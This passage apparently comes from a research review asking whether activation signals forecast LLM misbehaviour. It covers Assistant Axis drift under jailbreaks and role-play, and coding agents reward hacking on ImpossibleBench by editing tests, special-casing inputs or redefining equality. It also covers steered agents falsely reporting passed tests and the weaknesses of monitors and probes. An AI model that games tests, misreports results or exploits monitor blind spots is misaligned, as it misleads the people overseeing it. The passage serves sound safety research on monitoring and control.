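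One of the team's case studies follows a single conversation, which is closer to what a monitor would face. The user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and the projection began far from the assistant end. Qwen consistently gave unethical advice. Then the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, and the projection rose back into the normal range. The next harmful request was for help with a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the repeated attempts. The projection changed before the behavior did, but the change was toward recovery, and anyone reading the conversation could also see the user's ordinary questions.

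### How much the latest message explains

A model's projection depends heavily on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into vectors with a small text encoder and used the vectors to predict the projection of the model's next reply. The vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the projection high. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experience, and requests to write in a particular voice lowered it.

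The same vectors accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how much the projection had changed since the previous reply. This is consistent with the earlier result, because you can infer from a despairing message in the middle of a despairing conversation that the projection is low, but not that it has just dropped. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in the projection, the rest is random, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5. The message would then account for only about 12% of the variation in the change, even though earlier projections have no effect on the current one.

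Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position, though they note that the message itself grows out of the conversation. If a new message can move the projection most of the way by itself, a warning system can't predict that move from the previous turn's projection. The earlier projection can help only to the extent that the conversation is already heading in that direction, which someone reading the conversation may also be able to see.

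### Foreseeing behavior or registering the conversation

Activations can shift considerably without the model having done anything. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. They then replayed a scripted conversation, none of it written by Gemma, in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On questions related to the conversation, the probe's readings reversed, so false answers looked true. On general science questions, they stayed roughly the same. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped with each change of speaker.

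The probe measures truth rather than closeness to the assistant, and the team tested only a few conversations. But if the Assistant Axis behaves the same way, a falling projection may largely reflect the kind of conversation the model is in. The projection could still be useful, because a state that reflects the earlier conversation can also influence the next reply. Gemma answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly with no conversation in its context and none of them after the chakra conversation.

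Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, offer some direct evidence that a model's internal representations influence its later behavior. They used a conversation in which the user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to claim that it is conscious. A model stores the results of processing earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. Beckmann and Butlin shifted these stored results toward the assistant persona, only for the model's own past replies, without changing the text. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. Over 12 further questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully assistant) to 9 (fully the other character).

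The model's internal state during earlier replies seems to help determine later ones, beyond the effect of the words themselves. These results are preliminary and come from one conversation. The model had also already taken on a character, so the results are better evidence that an internal state persists than that it shifts before behavior does.

Beckmann and Butlin forced the projection to stay high while the model wrote its replies, but didn't alter it while the model read the user's messages. The readings during the user's messages were almost the same as in the normal conversation. At those tokens, the axis seems to track the user rather than the character the model is playing, so a monitor that takes its reading there to give an earlier warning could measure the wrong speaker.

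Undesirable chatbot replies can be partly predicted from the text alone. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had suffered harm. The share of undesirable content so far was the strongest predictor of an undesirable next turn, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (1 means no relationship), compared with 1.04 for conversation length. An internal measurement that rises with the amount of undesirable content so far would therefore look predictive in these conversations, even if it added no information beyond a count of that content.

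### Holding the projection in place

Lu and colleagues also tested whether keeping the projection up prevents harm. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ and intervenes only when the projection falls below it. With v scaled to length one, the rule for an activation h is:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 2 and the projection is 1.4, the minimum is −0.6, so the rule adds 0.6v and brings the projection up to 2. If the projection is 2.5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

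The team applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ close to the average projection of an ordinary assistant reply. This value works for a cap because small corrections do little damage, but it would not work as an alarm threshold because many ordinary replies would fall below it.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The team chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the reduction may be slightly overstated. It was also measured on 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that told the model from the outset to play someone likely to comply. For conversations that drift without a jailbreak, the evidence consists of case studies in which the same user messages were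 replayed with a cap in place. Qwen stopped reinforcing the user's delusions, and Llama treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

These results are evidence that the projection is more than a by-product, but steering has a larger effect in one direction than the other. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B in nine languages during a jailbreak that asks it to play a harmful character. Steering toward the assistant end lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%, while steering away from it raised the rate only to 58%. This fits the comparison of the angel and the demon, in that staying close to the assistant blocks most harm while moving away only makes harm possible.

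Capping doesn't show that an early fall in the projection causes later harm. The cap stays on throughout the conversation, so the whole benefit might come from its effect while the model writes the reply that would have been harmful. A better test would be to cap only the early turns, then remove the cap and see whether the later replies improve. Beckmann and Butlin's edit of the stored replies comes close to this, but they mainly measured how the model described itself, not whether it helped with harmful requests.

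Yoo and colleagues also found that a threshold set in English doesn't carry over to other languages. In all 30 other languages they tried, the model's ordinary state was already below the English threshold, and the gap tended to be larger for languages with less text on the web. A monitor using the English threshold could wrongly flag a user's switch to Swahili as drift.

### A slide or a snap

The lead time of any such monitor depends on how gradually the projection changes. If the projection falls by 0.2 per turn and harm begins at 1.0, an alarm set at 2.0 goes off five turns early, and a higher threshold would give more warning. If the projection stays level and then drops within a single turn, the alarm goes off in that turn regardless of the threshold.

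The curves that Lu and colleagues plotted for each domain average up to 100 conversations, and averaging can make sudden drops look like a gradual decline. If ten conversations each fall from 1 to 0 in one turn, the first at turn 3, the second at turn 4 and so on, their average falls by 0.1 per turn. The individual case studies are better evidence of gradual change. The projection sank slowly in several of them, though the team picked these cases as illustrations.

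Behavior can also worsen gradually. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a small Llama model that had to follow fixed writing rules while the user made conflicting style demands. The model began to exceed the word limit in the second turn, got worse as the demands accumulated, and recovered when a reminder repeated the rules.

An exploratory study of 26 dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B found evidence to the contrary. Fourteen dialogues tested an instruction never to use contractions such as "don't," and the other 12 tested safety instructions. The experimenter recorded activations every five turns from turn 5 to turn 30. Of the 21 dialogues in which the model eventually broke its instructions, 20 showed a sharp transition, most often around turn 10. Variability often rises as a system nears a tipping point, but it did not rise before these transitions.

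The readings are five turns apart, so a decline that took three or four turns would look sudden. The behavior can also only change abruptly, because a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't.

Activations at turn 5 predicted whether a dialogue would eventually fail with 71.4% accuracy. That equals 10 out of 14, which suggests the figure refers to the contraction dialogues. All 12 safety dialogues failed, so nine of the 14 contraction dialogues must have failed. Always predicting failure would have been right nine times out of 14 (64%), only one fewer than using the activations. The study covers one model and includes no steering or other intervention, so it gives reason to look for abrupt changes but is not evidence that they are typical.

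If they do turn out to be typical, an early reading could at best show which conversations are at higher risk, but not when they will turn harmful. A supervisor might watch those conversations more closely but wouldn't know at which turn to step in.

The two patterns can also be stages of the same process. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit an undesirable personality, such as a narcissist's, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question the same way. The probability stayed low, shot up and then leveled off. They explain this with a quantity that grows steadily, the log odds of the new personality:

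log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the strength of any steering, b reflects the model's initial leaning, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The behavior tips when the log odds pass zero, where the new behavior becomes more likely than not. As the log odds climb from −6 to −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the probability of the new behavior rises from 0.2% to 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Although the steps are equal, most of the visible change happens between −2 and 2. Predicted and observed tipping points had a correlation of 0.97.

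On this account, a monitor that could measure the log odds would detect their rise while the replies still looked normal, possibly long before an abrupt failure. But Bigelow and colleagues inferred this steady rise from the model's answers, not from its activations during a conversation. To test whether the activations show it too, researchers would have to record a projection at every turn and align individual runs by the turn at which the behavior changes. This is easier when the failure is clearly defined, such as a coding agent's first cheat.

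## Does an internal signal rise before a coding agent cheats?

It is easy to identify when a coding agent first cheats, because the cheat is usually a specific edit to a file. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure, such as a set of tests, in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might delete the test that exposes it. In one open model, an internal signal rises over the ten turns before such an edit. But the signal reaches the same level at some point in most runs without cheating, so its level alone is a poor warning sign.

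### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took problems from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, a test expects f(2) to equal 5 when the specification calls for 4. In another, the tests require both answers. The instructions forbid the agent to modify the tests, and the strictest version also tells it to stop and explain if the tests are flawed. An agent that passes may have edited the tests, written code that recognizes the test inputs, counted calls so that the same input gives different answers, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeds. Among tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of those with contradictory tests.

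On those same tasks, models cheated somewhat more when they could resubmit after a failure, with an average rate across models of 38%, compared with 33% when they could not. That fits the idea that failure makes an agent more likely to cheat, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for an internal sign of this effect.

### A direction made from stories

The team had each model write short passages on 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano, recovering data from a corrupted backup or training a rescue dog. In some passages, each attempt works more or less as expected, while in others, fixes break something else and the remaining work grows. The team took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of passage and called this direction task badness. The writing prompt banned emotional language and direct statements about how the task was going, so that the direction would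 reflect the situation rather than words like "disaster." None of the 1,774 passages involves cheating.

In Qwen3.6-27B, this direction separated unseen stories almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Because an agent's failures differ from these stories, the team also showed the model failing test output, followed by a sentence saying that its fix had now failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The projection rose as N increased from 1 to about 10, then leveled off. Increasing M had no comparable effect, so the direction doesn't simply track large numbers. The leveling off could be a problem in long runs, where the projection might be about the same after 30 failures as after 10.

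A model may also represent "going badly" in more than one way. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt that direction in Qwen3.6-27B, it was at right angles to the task badness direction, and neither direction could sort the other's examples better than chance. This may be because the two directions were built by quite different methods.

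### The climb before the cheat

In the main experiment, the team ran Qwen3.6-27B on contradictory tasks from ImpossibleBench and compared 48 runs in which the agent cheated with 48 in which it didn't. For each turn, they averaged the projection over the tokens the agent wrote and expressed it as a percentage of the activation's length. They aligned the cheating runs at the first edit to the test file. Honest runs have no such edit, so they aligned those at the median turn at which the others cheated.

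Over the ten turns before the cheating edit, the average projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% in the cheating runs and by 0.2 points in the honest runs. The two groups separated about five turns before the edit. The average in the cheating runs peaked at 6.5% in the turn after the edit, while the agent was reasoning about changing a file that its instructions protected. It then fell to an average of 0.8% over the last three turns, close to the level on solvable tasks, while the honest runs ended at 5.6%.

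The fall makes sense if the direction tracks how the task seems to be going, since a cheat makes the failing tests pass. A supervisor who checked only the end of each run would therefore get low readings from runs that cheated and high readings from runs that failed honestly.

### Level and rise

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that in 73% of honest runs, the projection at some point reaches the level at which agents cheat, so an alarm set at that level would flag those runs too.

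A fixed alarm threshold can fail partly because runs have different baselines. In an invented example, one agent's projection climbs from 2% to 5% before it cheats, while an honest agent's stays at 6%. An alarm set at 5.5% misses the cheat and flags the honest run from the start. An alarm set to detect a rise of two percentage points catches the cheat and doesn't flag the honest run.

The other reason is that a noisy reading has more chances to cross the threshold in a long run. If an honest run had a 2% chance of crossing at each turn, independently of the other turns, about 70% of such runs would cross at least once in 60 turns.

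To account for different baselines between runs, the team compared each run with its own past. They calculated the average projection over the three turns before the cheat, then subtracted the average for the period ten to twenty turns before the cheat. The projection had risen in 85% of the cheating runs, and the size of the rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77. At a typical cheat, the projection was higher than in 95% of that run's earlier turns.

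An AUROC of 0.77 is well above chance but still modest. If the rises in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that caught 80% of the cheats would also flag about 42% of the honest runs, even if it checked each run only once. A live monitor would compute the rise at every turn, which gives honest runs dozens of chances to trigger it. The runs also came from only one or two tasks, so the right setting could be different for other work.

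Many other directions rise too. The team split task badness into a mood component, the part that 53 emotion directions can account for, and a remainder that describes the state of the task. The AUROC was 0.80 for the mood component and 0.75 for the remainder. Directions for guilt, remorse and shame scored 0.70 to 0.74, while projections onto calm and peaceful fell. With 48 runs in each group, these differences are too small to rank the directions.

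### Looking back from a known cheat

The curves that separate five turns before a cheat are averages aligned to cheats the team already knew about, which can make a signal look more predictive than it is.

Suppose every run, honest or not, has a couple of periods in which failures accumulate and the projection rises for ten turns. At the end of such a period, the agent sometimes cheats. If you align the cheating runs at the cheat, all of them are at the end of a rise, so their average rises. If you align the honest runs at turn 45, some are rising, some are falling and some are between periods, so their average is flat. The chart would show a clear separation several turns before the cheat, even though the honest runs had just as many rises.

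The 73% figure suggests that something like this happens in Qwen, at least in part. But a forecast starts from a climb at a given turn, so its accuracy depends on how often a cheat follows. Measuring that, or measuring lead time properly, would require applying one fixed rule at every turn of every run and counting both the cheats it predicts and the false alarms. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues don't report such a test.

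Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a monitor on activations from Qwen3-8B as it wrote code, using 173,561 short runs. The monitor scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. On complete turns, its AUROC for telling cheating from honest attempts at the same problem was 0.987. When it read only the first 75% of a turn, its AUROC was 0.949. But the 75% point can't be identified until the turn is over, and by then the agent may already have written the code that cheats. Jiang and colleagues say these results don't establish detection before the action. They also warn that the monitor may not transfer. On a different set of programming tasks with a planted shortcut, the same version scored 0.634.

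The choice of starting point matters just as much when the signal's lead over cheating is measured in tokens. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor for GPT-OSS-20B before the model had learned to cheat. They recorded its activations as it read honest and cheating solutions written by another model. They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that cheated frequently after further training. The monitor distinguished cheating tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged every cheating reply and 14 honest ones, ten of which contained reasoning about an exploit.

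That result is about detection. For timing, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a related method that groups the model's internal states into clusters without using labels for cheating. They aligned the cheating replies at the first token marked as cheating and found that, on average, the internal states had begun to resemble the cheating clusters before that token. However, the marks cover only passages that commit to an exploit or carry it out, and leave out passages that only consider one. The internal shift could therefore coincide with text that openly considers the exploit, in which case it would come before the commitment but not before the first visible sign.

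### Peaks just before the edit

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried something closer to a forecast. They used 103 runs of Qwen3.5-27B on impossible tasks. Each run lasted up to 120 turns, and 42 runs ended in a cheat. Their direction is derived from the cheating itself, unlike task badness. It contrasts sentences in which the model moves toward a cheat with sentences in which it declines to cheat, for instance by accepting that the tests will fail.

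Before a cheat, this projection fluctuated more than it rose. The team therefore compared two summaries of the last stretch of reasoning before a tool call, the average projection and the maximum. A short spike raises the maximum much more than the average. If the projection is 10 for five tokens and 0 for the other 95, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 10. They then tested whether each summary helped predict that the next tool call would be a cheating edit, after accounting for the turn number, the amount of earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions. The maximum was consistently the better predictor.

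The signal predicts one action after the agent's reasoning has already been written, and that reasoning often mentions the cheat. In the run that Meek and colleagues plot in detail, sentences about cheating appear before the edit. An alarm based on the signal could stop the edit, but so could someone reading the reasoning.

The team also found that some of the activity that rises before a cheat rises before other decisions too. The activations for cheating and for declining to cheat have a good deal in common, perhaps because both tend to come at the end of a stretch of reasoning. To isolate this shared part, the team built a direction for being close to the next tool call, using turns that involved neither cheating nor declining to cheat. Projections onto it rose before both cheating edits and honest submissions. Honest submissions are therefore a better comparison for cheats than ordinary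 moments in the middle of a task, because a study that used only those moments could mistake an approaching tool call for a sign of cheating.

The slow climb and the sudden peaks need not conflict, even though both teams studied Qwen models on impossible tasks. Task badness measures how bad the agent's situation is, which worsens over many turns. Meek and colleagues' direction measures something closer to the idea of cheating, which can appear within a few sentences. If so, the slow signal could show when cheating is more likely and the fast one when it is about to happen, but nobody has tracked both in the same runs.

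### Weaker patterns in other models

The rise is clearest in Qwen on impossible tasks. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether it also occurs when a task can be solved honestly by giving models competitive programming problems along with a forbidden function, zzz, that returns the answer. Qwen's task badness again rose before it called zzz and was higher than in runs without cheating. But only five runs involved cheating, all on the same problem, which is too few to estimate how reliable the rise is.

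In GPT-OSS-20B, the projection rose with the number of failures, as it did in Qwen, but only at the tokens that mark the start of a turn. On the programming problems, it was high throughout the cheating runs instead of climbing before the cheat, and it was also high throughout the runs that failed honestly. It therefore distinguished struggling agents from the others but didn't identify which would cheat. The team suggests that the difference from Qwen may arise because GPT-OSS-20B makes tool calls almost continually, with little reasoning in between.

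Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on ImpossibleBench. At the time of the cheat, the signal was about two thirds of a standard deviation higher in cheating runs than in honest ones. If both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen cheating run would have a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest run about 68% of the time.

The rise disappeared when the team moved Gemma to *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents chances to cheat in many kinds of work, including research and office tasks. In the part they used, the agent writes a report for a client, and a reviewer keeps rejecting it as worse than a competitor's. Each rejection shows where to find the competitor's file, and using it counts as cheating. Task badness was higher in the 43 cheating runs than in the 72 honest ones only at the moment of the cheat. Most of the cheating agents opened the file after at most one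 rejection, which left little time for a signal of mounting failure to build up. Such a signal also can't warn of a cheat that the agent doesn't treat as one. The instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the file, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it regarded this as wrong.

### Steering the agent away from "going badly"

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether task badness influences cheating by adding or subtracting its vector from Qwen's activations while the model worked. They used two tasks. Qwen almost always cheats on the first and cheats less than half the time on the second. A dose of −0.25 means subtracting a vector a quarter as long as the activation.

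| Dose | Cheating, first task | Cheating, second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | |
| −0.375 | 10% | |
| −0.25 | 39% | |
| −0.125 | 83% | |
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | | 75% |
| +0.25 | | 87% |

At a dose of −0.25, a random direction did not change the cheating rate on the first task. Subtracting nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, lowered the rate to 83%. Subtracting a direction for impossible tasks lowered it to 80%, desperation to 64%, and task badness to 39%. Subtracting the mood component alone lowered it slightly more, to 33%.

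The moderate dose seems to work by making the agent more persistent. Qwen still identified the contradiction between the tests but kept submitting honest fixes, often until it reached the limit. When it did cheat, it did so at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering.

The strongest dose ended cheating because the agent wrongly believed it had succeeded and so had no reason to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed right after reading output showing that they had failed. Among runs without a cheat, the share of replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradiction fell from 99% at −0.25 to 10% at −0.5. The usual check for side effects would have missed this because it uses a task the agent can solve, where believing that the tests have passed is correct. At the same dose, Qwen solved the normal version of the task in all 20 runs.

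The two lower doses are therefore the better evidence that the direction influences cheating, but they don't show that the natural climb has much effect. That climb, from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, is about a tenth of the moderate dose. If the effect is proportional to the size of the push, the results at ±0.125 imply that the climb would shift the cheating rate by about 3 percentage points on the first task and 6 on the second. The true effect could be larger, because the team steered at only one layer and the natural change is present at many. The team concludes that natural variation along this direction probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

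The capping experiment by Meek and colleagues comes closer to testing changes of the size that occur naturally. They adapted the method that Lu and colleagues used to set a floor on the Assistant Axis, but set a ceiling on the cheating direction instead, so the intervention removes only peaks that the model produced itself. With the mildest limit, cheating fell from 27% to 10% of 60 runs, and with a stricter one it fell to 3%, with no loss on the solvable versions. Part of the drop may come from the direction's overlap with finishing a task, since pushing against it also makes the model more likely to stop and submit a failing solution.

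Steering gave mixed results in the other models. In Gemma on ImpossibleBench, subtracting the task-badness direction lowered cheating from 42% to 20% and adding it raised cheating to 56%, while a random direction made no significant difference. On CheatBench, neither subtracting nor adding task badness had a significant effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions lowered it to under 1%. That random direction also tripled the model's output length and led it to solve far more problems honestly. Under the team's preset rule, the effect in GPT-OSS-20B did not count as specific to task badness.

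### When the signal appears in each model family

Other monitors look for reward hacking itself, whatever state leads up to it. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained versions of three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B, on data containing between 0% and 100% examples of reward hacking. Their monitor uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. A linear classifier then turns the features into a probability of hacking at each token. The team trained the monitor only on the 0% and 100% versions and tested it on the mixtures as well. For versions trained on at least some reward hacking, its verdicts agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.96. (F1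 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cheats caught, and 1 is perfect.)

The timing of the signal during reasoning depended on the model family. In Llama, the signal was high early and then declined. In Qwen, it rose toward the end. Falcon resembled Qwen when 5% or 10% of its training examples contained reward hacking, but at higher shares the signal was spread more evenly. Each pattern held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that detects only a late rise would therefore suit Qwen but miss the early signal in Llama.

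A signal that appears early in a text doesn't necessarily warn that cheating is about to start. Jiang and colleagues point out that the training labels record which version of the model wrote a text, not whether that text cheats. A high probability in the first few tokens might mean only that the monitor has detected a model trained to cheat. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show when the model will cheat. The study also didn't mark when cheating began, so it can't measure any lead the signal had.

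### The same activation in different surroundings

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied the same monitor to agents. They added actions that invite cheating to ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. The table gives the results for Qwen, with one row for each share of reward hacking in the training data.

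| Reward hacking in training | Average hacking score | Steps with a cheating action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score rarely cheated, while the version with the lowest score cheated more often than the one trained on no reward hacking. Scores didn't track cheating any better across model families. Falcon trained entirely on reward hacking had an average score of 0.999 but never took a cheating action.

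Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of the model's general disposition, which leads to cheating only when circumstances allow. For example, an agent can choose an easy grader only if one is available. To predict the agent's next action, they therefore combined the activation score with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and with context. The context included the step number, the previous action and whether a cheating action was available.

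The activation score alone predicted bad next actions, including invalid or counterproductive ones, barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.565. Entropy alone reached 0.601, and all signals combined reached 0.667. For cheating actions specifically, the activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.769, slightly higher than with entropy added (0.744) or with all signals combined (0.756). However, adding entropy raised the score from 0.134 to 0.156 on a measure that gives more weight to the accuracy of the top-ranked alarms, on which guessing scored 0.025.

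Even the activation score would raise many false alarms. Flagging the riskiest 20% of the 7,322 steps caught 68% of the 184 cheating actions. That is about 125 cheats among 1,464 flagged steps, or nearly 11 false alarms for every cheat caught. The steps also come from all five versions of Qwen, so some of the predictive power may come from telling the versions apart. Within the 50% version alone, activations predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.834, but that was the best of several settings and rests on only 39 cheating actions.

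In WebShop, a simulated online store where the risk was a bad purchase, activations and entropy together predicted Qwen's risky actions with an AUROC of 0.596, based on 30 bad purchases. Wilhelm and Kao didn't compare the kinds of information separately there. They also plotted the hacking score over the reasoning before risky actions in ALFWorld. The score differed between risky and safe steps in some cases, but the size and direction of the difference varied between versions of the model, and the score did not always rise before a risky action.

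## Can probes predict several steps ahead that an agent will fail its task?

An agent can also fail without cheating, by searching the wrong places, undoing its own work or running out of steps. Linear probes can often identify such runs a few steps before they end. *Goal-Drift Probes*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, interprets this as an early warning that the agent is losing track of its objective. The probes also predict failure on new runs, but less accurately. However, they may be detecting hard tasks and runs that can no longer succeed more than loss of the objective.

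### Three steps ahead in a household game

ALFWorld, the simulation to which Wilhelm and Kao added cheating actions, is normally a text game about chores. The agent reads a task, such as finding two CDs and putting them in a safe, and types commands to move around a house. In common set-ups, a run fails if the agent hasn't finished within 50 steps.

*Goal-Drift Probes* used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as its agent. One set of linear probes identified which task the agent was working on, with a balanced accuracy of 83.4% (the average of the accuracies for each task). Another set predicted three steps in advance whether the run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.989.

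The failure probes scored far above two controls and above a baseline that used only the agent's behavior. The first control, a random projection, reads the activations along randomly chosen directions instead of learned ones. If it had scored almost as well as the probes, learning the directions would have added little, as in the sleeper-agent experiment. The second control shuffles the outcomes among the runs, which is a version of the random-label check that Belinkov reviews.

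A late step number is itself a sign of failure, because a successful run ends when the chore is done, while a failing one often continues to the limit. The experimenters controlled for this separately by removing the part of the activations that changes linearly with the step number, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher at every layer. Nonlinear patterns can remain after this subtraction. If one of the numbers in the activation runs 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 over five steps, its best-fitting straight line is flat, so the subtraction leaves the pattern intact and a probe can still use it to tell the ends of a run from the middle.

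| Test of the failure probes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original runs | 0.989 |
| Task types left out of training | 0.99 on average |
| Two fresh collections with new random seeds | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| A separate set of ALFWorld games, about 970 runs | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B as the agent | 0.97 to 0.98 |

When the probe's score drops from 0.989 to 0.90 on fresh collections, the share of pairs of runs it ranks in the wrong order rises about ninefold, from one in 90 to one in ten. Leaving out task types didn't lower the score, but testing on newly collected runs did, so part of the original score probably came from something that runs in one collection share, such as particular rooms and object positions.

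The experimenters also built a separate direction for each type of failure. Every pair of directions had a cosine of at least 0.79, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles, and they concluded that there is a single "about-to-fail" direction. Some of that similarity may come from the method. If every direction contrasts one type of failure with the same successful runs, the shared comparison group makes the directions more similar. Even if the average vectors for two failure types and for the successful runs were equal in length and at right angles to each other, the two resulting directions would have a cosine of 0.5. The remaining similarity could reflect anything that failing runs have in common, including a long history without progress.

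### Familiar starts and neighboring frames

A robot study shows how using runs from one collection can inflate a probe's score. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded activations from OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with a clear view and in 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the last 15 steps before a failure. Among steps from failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. A monitor that checked whether tiny changes to the image altered the robot's action did no better than chance.

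Mahato and Ren point out that a probe could get this score without detecting signs of a coming failure. It might respond to the visual change itself, or identify a starting state from its training data, because each test attempt began from the same arrangement of objects as a training attempt. If the robot tends to drop the bowl about 200 steps into a certain scene, the probe could predict the drop from the scene and the stage of the attempt alone. Consecutive images are also nearly identical, so a probe trained on one step has in effect been trained on the next.

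Researchers usually put all the steps of an attempt in either the training set or the test set, so that neighboring frames don't end up in both. That doesn't help when a test attempt is nearly identical to a training attempt. The software also set each visual disturbance from the random seed, task, attempt and step number, so the same disturbance could recur at the same step, and a probe could use it to tell which step it was.

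When the team applied the probe unchanged to attempts in which the camera image jittered, its AUROC fell to 0.689, still above chance. The probe therefore detects more than the rectangle, but it may be detecting poor image quality or progress through the task. These attempts also did not include new starting states. Mahato and Ren call for tests with new starting states and new seeds. *Goal-Drift Probes* tests new seeds, so 0.88 to 0.91 is a better estimate of how well its probes work than 0.989.

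### Failing without losing the goal

Many failing ALFWorld agents pursue the right goal badly, unlike the drifting agents in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation, which competently pursue the wrong one. For example, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) describes a slightly perturbed model working on the two-CD task. The model picks up a CD in its second step, moves it from shelf to shelf, and repeatedly takes the other CD back out of the safe. It is still handling the right objects shortly before it reaches the 50-step limit.

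*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which an agent has to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. The agent understands the task and sensibly searches the shelves, but it is wrong about what is in the room and tries to get the roll from a drawer that doesn't exist.

Researchers often call such failures "drift" anyway. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* applies the term to an agent that keeps searching a topic after finding the key information. *Multi²* (2026) interprets invalid commands and loops in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, as "objective drift." Mahato and Ren's software recorded a "goal_drift" event whenever the robot had barely moved closer to its target in 25 steps, so a jammed arm could also trigger the event.

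Completing a task doesn't prove that an agent remembered its goal either. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed search order, plus one observed fact about each container, is enough to solve ALFWorld. An agent could follow such a routine without tracking its progress toward the goal.

The probes for task identity are better suited to detecting drift than the failure probes. If an agent loses its goal, the task reading should weaken or switch to another task before the run fails, and it should stay steady in runs that fail for other reasons. Experimenters could also restate the task when the failure probe fires. A reminder should help an agent that has forgotten its goal more often than a neutral message of the same length, but do little for an agent that can't find the second CD. *Drift No More?* found that reminders helped a model return to its writing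 rules, so the test is practical.

### Hard tasks

A probe can also predict failure by detecting that a task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the easy task and 0.9 to every run of the hard task has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 runs. Its AUROC within each task is 0.5, because it assigns the same risk to the runs that fail and the runs that succeed.

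With many tasks, the ordinary AUROC almost ignores comparisons within a task. If w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model, then:

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

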